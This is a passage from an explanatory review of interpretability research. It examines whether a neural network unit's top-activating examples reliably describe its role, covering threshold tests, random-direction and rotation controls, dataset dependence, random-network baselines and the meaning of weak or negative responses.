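Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold that best separated monarchs from other images. They scored each threshold by adding the share of monarchs above it to the share of other images below it, then subtracting 1. The best score was 0.82, but because monarchs are so rare, around 99% of the images above that threshold were not monarchs. For example, a threshold with 92% of the monarchs and 10% of the other images above it would also score 0.82, but only about 1,100 of the 73,000 images above it would be monarchs.

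No unit examined did well on a strict measure, the share of a class's images that ranked above every image from other classes. The best result was 8%, again for monarchs. For a few units, the top-ranked images and the average activations suggested different labels. One unit's highest-ranked image was a flat-coated retriever, and people shown images optimised for the unit said "dogs", but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

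These tests are harsh in that they count ImageNet classes, whereas the workers in the study by Zhou and colleagues could name any feature they saw. A unit that responded to every orange-and-black wing pattern would fail as a monarch detector, even though "orange-and-black wing pattern" would describe it well. Gale and colleagues accept that their units respond to unknown features that occur more often in some classes than in others, and that when to call a unit an "object detector" is a matter of terminology. Their results show that "monarch butterfly" is a bad label for unit 1199, but another label might fit it.

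Some units do pass the strict test. Earlier work by members of the same group found units in small recurrent networks that responded more to every word containing a certain letter, such as "j", than to any word without it. For such a unit, the top-ranked examples represent the rest. Those networks were far smaller than AlexNet and had to hold several words in memory at once, which may have favoured such units.

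*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) checks whether its own labels still fit images further down the ranking. It labels a unit using CLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase matches a picture, to find the word that best fits the unit's 100 strongest images. For the units that were easiest to label, the paper shows random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The labels fitted well at 0.1%, but at 1% and 5% many images showed quite different things that were only slightly related to the label. Colour labels fitted these lower-ranked images better than other labels did.

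Part of this decline is unavoidable. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 for each class, so the top 0.1% is the size of one class. Even a perfect detector for one breed of dog would have no images of that breed left below that point, and the next images would show whatever came closest. If the unit barely responds to those images, they hardly count against the label. Checking whether they count requires measuring how the unit affects the output on each image.

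Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, made that measurement for every channel in ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. They set one channel at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and its loss, a measure of error, changed on each validation image. A channel's impact I(x) on image x is the average of these two changes, each as a fraction of the network's total. They ranked the images by the channel's activation and calculated

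TI(β) = Σ |I(x)| over the top β of images / Σ |I(x)| over all images

If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β.

| Images included | Share of images (β) | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last block | Share of effect, all channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
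| 25,000 | 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The 15 images that MILAN uses to describe a channel account for about a quarter of one percent of its effect. Strong activations matter more than weak ones, since each of the top 100 images has about seven or eight times the average effect, but there are too few of them to account for much of the total.

The measure adds up absolute changes, so an image on which the channel spoils a correct answer counts as much as one on which it helps. Setting a channel to zero can also put the network in a state that no real image produces. The table therefore shows the images on which the output depends on a channel, but on many of them the channel may do nothing a person could name.

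In at least some channels, the images with lower activations also have a theme. The strongest images for channel 136 in the last block show snow, skis and sleds, while those with lower activations show dogs and similar animals. Channel 140 is less of a problem for the ranking because it responds to birds at every level, though the kind of bird varies with the level.

To describe such channels, Oikarinen and Weng replace the single label with a weighted list. If P(c | x) is the probability that image x contains concept c, the predicted activation is

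s(x) = w₁ · P(c₁ | x) + w₂ · P(c₂ | x) + …

with at most ten concepts, fitted to the channel's whole range of activations. For channel 136, the list begins with snowmobile (2.78), ski (2.60) and sled (1.97). They then compared predicted and real activations on 10,000 images that they had not used for fitting. For channels in the last block, the average correlation was 0.09 for MILAN's descriptions, 0.12 for Network Dissection's labels, 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's and 0.38 for the best weighted lists.

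The lists contain more concepts than the older labels and, unlike them, cover the whole range, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each difference. A correlation of 0.38 also means the prediction accounts for only about 14% of the variance. Still, the older labels, which researchers had mostly judged against top images, predict very little about how these channels behave on an ordinary photograph. Across ResNet-50 as a whole, the strongest inputs are a poor guide to the rest, though some units are exceptions.

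### Is a single unit the right thing to read?

Ranking usually starts with one neuron or one channel, but the procedure doesn't require this. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues asked whether there is good reason to focus on single units. Two of the group, Dumitru Erhan and Rob Fergus, had already worked on ways to display what activates a unit.

Let φ(x) be the list of activations in a layer for image x. To interpret unit i, researchers find the images with the highest φ(x) · eᵢ, where eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a list v of random numbers and ranked held-out images by φ(x) · v, both for a network trained on handwritten digits and for AlexNet.

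The images that most activated a random direction had as much in common as those that most activated a single unit. In the digit network, one random direction seemed to respond to a loop at the lower left, and one unit to a round stroke at the bottom. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units. They judged the similarity by eye and printed rows of example images, but did not count how often units and random directions had a theme. They also noted that these images do not explain how the network behaves on other inputs.

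A random direction might look meaningful because a single strongly activated unit can dominate its weighted sum. In a layer of 256 units, the weights of a random direction of length 1 are typically about 0.06, and the largest is about 0.17. Suppose an image activates the most heavily weighted unit at 100 and the other 255 units at around 2. The first unit adds 17 to the sum, and the others together add or subtract about 2. The image ranks near the top for the random direction because it ranks near the top for that one unit. A display of the strongest images could then show a theme that comes from a few individual units, even if no later layer uses the random direction.

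Bau and colleagues answered Szegedy's group with a test that needs no judgement by eye. They took the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, in a version trained on scenes, and multiplied the list of activations f(x) by a random rotation Q. Each new channel was then a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, because the rest of the network, g, can undo it:

g′(r) = g(Qᵀr)

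A network that applies g′, which compensates for the rotation, to the rotated activations gives exactly the same answers as the original. If meaningful directions were equally common throughout activation space, the rotated channels should match as many concepts as the original channels did.

After the full rotation, the number of distinct concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%. When Bau and colleagues applied only part of the rotation, the number fell gradually as the rotation increased. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the full rotation on AlexNets trained on either a larger set of scenes or ImageNet, and the number dropped substantially in both cases.

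Both findings can be true. Szegedy and colleagues asked whether a few top images look alike, while Bau and colleagues asked whether a channel's strongest regions coincide with a concept that people had outlined in advance. A random direction could pass the first test and fail the second, which is harder. The rotation result is a count of distinct concepts, so it would also fall if rotated channels still matched concepts but many matched the same few. Even so, it is much stronger evidence than rows of pictures, and it shows that single units in these networks are better places to look for concepts than random directions.

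Ranking a unit's top-activating examples does not show that single units are the best places to look. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains why many researchers moved on to carefully chosen directions in activation space. Many neurons are polysemantic, and one explanation is that networks spread each feature over several neurons. A network may also represent more features than it has neurons by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover those directions.

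The same paper warns that a direction may not mean the same thing at every strength. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, a − 1), where a is the activation along some direction. The unit outputs 0 at a = 0.5 and 2 at a = 3. Scaling up the activation changes which later units are active, so a label based on the strongest activations may not describe what the weaker ones do.

Experiments that change activations show that whether a single unit is the right thing to interpret depends on the unit and the network. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found that intervening on neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels did no better on most tasks than intervening on neurons chosen at random. Neurons with labels about numerical expressions did better than random, but worse than neurons chosen by how well their activations correlated with the target pattern. In the first layer,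 the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the causal effect, but that is still hundreds of neurons. The paper found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. In another network, however, changing Radford's sentiment unit could change the tone of a whole review.

A unit can also be too large. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied language models trained so that nearly all their weights are zero, which leaves each neuron with few connections. One neuron in a model of Python code is active mostly on numbers, so its top-activating examples would suggest the label "digits". The researchers described each of its nine nonzero input weights separately and found that some mattered for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit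 numbers. "Digits" is a fair label for the neuron's activation, but it doesn't distinguish the different roles of these weights.

### Would another dataset give the same label?

The best place to test this is a classifier's output layer, where each unit's meaning is known in advance. In their CLIP-Dissect study, Oikarinen and Weng used the 1,000 output units of ResNet-50, one for each ImageNet class. They kept the network, the labelling program and the list of 1,000 possible names the same, and changed only the collection of images they ranked.

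| Images ranked | Output units with the correct label |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 training set | 46.2% |
| Broden | 70.5% |
| ImageNet validation set | 95.0% |
| ImageNet validation set and Broden | 95.4% |

CIFAR-100 contains no pictures of birds or dogs. When the researchers ranked its images for the little blue heron and great white heron output units, the top images showed dolphins and dinosaurs. Someone who saw only those images would have had no reason to think of herons. Using the same dataset, the program did better than a person could have, naming the right species for 22 of 59 bird units and the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units. But it had a list of candidate names, which people who label hidden units don't have.

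Nobody knows the correct label for a hidden unit, so the comparable test is whether two datasets suggest the same label. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked sentences from several text collections by how strongly they activated the same BERT units. They found that a unit's top sentences could share one clear pattern in one collection and a different pattern in another. They attributed this partly to each collection covering only a narrow range of the sentences possible in English. A researcher using one collection would have seen a convincing pattern and had no sign that it differed elsewhere.

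The size of the collection also matters. Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, built a network to imitate a cell in the monkey's visual area V4 and searched for the images that activated it most. The highest response rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of images. The search had to cover a million images before the top ones looked like those from the full search of 30 million. This was one model cell, but Xiao and Kreiman had found a similar slow rise for units in image networks.

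Even a second sample from the same source can change the result. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested this for individual weights, with a procedure that ranks text by a weight's effect instead of a unit's activation:

1. Remove one weight and measure how much the model's prediction changes at every token.
2. Give a language model the passages that account for 90% of the change, and have it write short rules, in the form of computer code, that say where the weight matters.
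3. Restore the weight only where a rule holds, and measure what share of the lost performance returns. This is the rule's *recovery*.
4. Restore the weight only where the rule does not hold, and measure the same share, called the *inverse*.
5. Score the rule as min(recovery, 1 − inverse), and keep the best of about 100 rules.

A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and held for no more than half of all tokens. The researchers scored each rule on the text it came from, then on new text, and finally on ten more samples. To pass the last test, a weight needed a high average score that was statistically distinguishable from failure.

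| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes on new text | Passes reliably on ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model of general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

For Pythia-70m, more than half of the apparent successes disappeared on new text. Only 47% of the variation in scores across its weights persisted from sample to sample, compared with 85–90% in the sparse models. This result about weights bears only indirectly on activation rankings, but it shows how easily a description can fit one sample of text by luck. The new text came from the same source as the old, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not test whether their rules hold for other kinds of writing.

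A ranking can only show inputs that are in its dataset, so this assumption has no general justification. It is less clear how often the problem changes a label, because the table for ResNet-50 covers only output units and the BERT study covers one older language model. None of these experiments measures how many hidden units in recent language models would get a different label if the examples came from a different collection of text.

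### Does a readable pattern come from training?

A network with random weights is a good control, as it was when Nie's group tested deconvolution. If a method finds as many readable units in a random network as in a trained one, readability alone is not evidence that the trained network has learned anything.

Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the control to sparse autoencoders in 2025. They trained autoencoders on the activations of transformers with random weights, and automated scoring rated the resulting features about as interpretable as features from trained transformers. This can happen because the autoencoders were still trained, using activations from real text. A random transformer gives each token its own starting list of numbers, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for the word "press" even though the transformer has learned nothing about the word.

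A high score for a feature's label doesn't show that the transformer learned the feature. But two sets of autoencoder features with similar average scores can still differ in kind. Features of a random transformer may mostly respond to single words, while those of a trained one may respond to topics or grammar. If so, a test like the one Geva's group used, removing the last token of a text and measuring the drop in activation, ought to distinguish the two sets.

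The comparison with an untrained network came out differently for the face unit of Le and colleagues, which separated faces from other images far better than any unit in the same network before training. They measured how well the unit picked out images labeled as faces, whereas the automated scores for autoencoder features measure how well a label predicts a feature's activations. A random network can score well on the second kind of test if its features follow simple properties of the input.

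Human ratings of the labels need a control too. Oikarinen and Weng paid online workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well CLIP-Dissect's descriptions matched each unit's ten strongest images. The average rating was 3.57. For a small number of units, they substituted a description chosen at random from the list of words, and these averaged 2.61. Measured from the bottom of the scale, the random descriptions scored nearly two thirds as high as the real ones. Oikarinen and Weng attributed this to noise in the ratings.

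Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim built a control into the score. Suppose a rule holds for a random fraction p of all tokens, regardless of what the weight does. Restoring the weight at those tokens should recover about p of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else should recover about 1 − p. The score is then min(p, 1 − (1 − p)), which equals p. Since a rule may cover at most half of the tokens, a meaningless rule should score no more than about 0.5, well below the 0.75 needed to pass. The best of 100 rules can still score well by chance, which is why the tests on new text matter.

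These results are less conclusive than the ones about the top of the ranking. Random controls have shown that certain pictures and scores can look good without any learning. None of these studies tests whether the same is true of an ordinary top-nine display, by fairly comparing one from a trained image classifier with one from a random classifier.

### Do weak and negative responses mean anything?

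Most of the evidence on this question comes from studies of brains. Gondur and colleagues recorded V4 cells in awake macaques viewing flashed natural images and measured the skewness of each cell's response distribution. If a cell is a detector, most images should produce little response and a few should produce a large one, which gives the distribution one long tail. Skewness is near 0 for a distribution with two similar tails and around 2 or more for one with a single long tail.

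| Cells or units | Median skewness |
|---|---|
| Cells in the primary visual cortex | 1.17 |
| V4 cells, the group's own recordings | 0.87 |
| V4 cells, an earlier dataset | 0.41 |
| Cells in the inferotemporal cortex | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 units, early layer | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 units, middle layer | 2.06 |
| ResNet-50 units, late layer | 4.43 |

By this measure, ResNet-50's later units look like detectors, and the brain cells mostly do not. To find out what lies in the lower tail, Gondur and colleagues trained a network to predict each V4 cell's responses and used it to search 500,000 images for the ten that should produce the strongest response and the ten that should produce the weakest. They then showed these images to the monkey. A typical image from the predicted strongest ten produced a higher response than 98.5% of randomly chosen images, and a typical image from the predicted weakest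 ten produced a lower response than about 94% of them.

The weakest images had distinct features, though the researchers had expected them to be blank or dull. These images, which the researchers call *anti-preferred*, reduced the cells' firing below its level during a plain grey screen. Karantzas and colleagues found much the same in V4 and the primary visual cortex with other methods.

Gondur and colleagues also tested whether people need these images. Participants saw two images and chose the one that would produce the larger response in a model V4 cell, and learned after each choice whether they were right. Some had first seen the images that produced the cell's strongest responses, some those that produced its weakest, some both and some neither. People who had seen both sets did best, while those who had seen only the first set did about as well as those who had seen neither. The experiment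 used only ten cells, all of them models because responses from real cells were too noisy for people to predict.

The result was different for ten units from ResNet-50. The strongest images alone helped people as much as both sets together, so a display of top images left out little that people could use. The weakest images still contained information. When the researchers trained a program to predict these units from 2,000 images, it did best when the images came from both ends of the ranking. They explain this with the example of a unit that detects dogs. A program that sees only dogs may learn small differences between breeds but never learn that cats and aeroplanes don't activate the unit.

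In the V4 models, the top of the ranking did not predict the bottom, although it does for a cell that responds to the angle of an edge, whose least preferred angle is typically at right angles to its most preferred one. Two V4 model cells with similar preferred images usually had different anti-preferred ones, and the researchers found no relationship between the two ends beyond what chance would give. They tested 219 model cells and allow that a larger sample might change this result.

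Artificial units differ from cells in a way that limits what negative responses can do. Many units apply the function max(0, z) to their summed input z, so every negative value becomes zero and later layers cannot tell one from another. Many language models instead use a smoother function called GELU:

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This function reduces small negative values and brings large negative ones close to zero.

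For one neuron in the sparse model of simple stories, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim looked at both extremes of z, the value before GELU. The strongest positive values came on verbs of speech, such as "announced", "whispered" and "said", and the strongest negative values mostly on "is" and "are". Someone who saw only the top excerpts would label the neuron "speech verbs" and miss the negative end. The outputs in the table are calculated from the formula.

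| Tokens | Value before GELU (z) | Output to the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest speech verbs | About 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Average token | −2.0 | −0.05 |
| Strongest negative tokens, mostly "is" and "are" | About −7 | 0.00 |

So the negative end is a real pattern in what the neuron computes, but the next layer receives almost the same output for "is" as for an average word. The label "speech verbs" therefore describes the neuron's effect on the model with little loss, but an explanation of how the neuron picks out speech verbs has to include the negative contributions. The neuron has 86 nonzero input weights, and the researchers described the 20 with the largest effects. Six raise the neuron's value on speech verbs. Three lower it on verbs like "thought" and "believed", which appear in similar sentences, and one lowers it on "would" and "could". These four resemble Barlow's veto, in which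 some inputs stop a cell from responding to the wrong thing.

The label for the negative end is also less certain than it looks. Seven of the 20 weights respond to commas and full stops, and in these stories "is" and "are" tend to come a word or two after punctuation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim think this explains much of the strong negative response. Ranking from the bottom therefore has the same weakness as ranking from the top, because the words at the extreme may only occur alongside the cause of the response. The two researchers examined one neuron this way, in a small model with unusually few connections, so it is still unknown how many neurons in ordinary language models have a distinct negative end.
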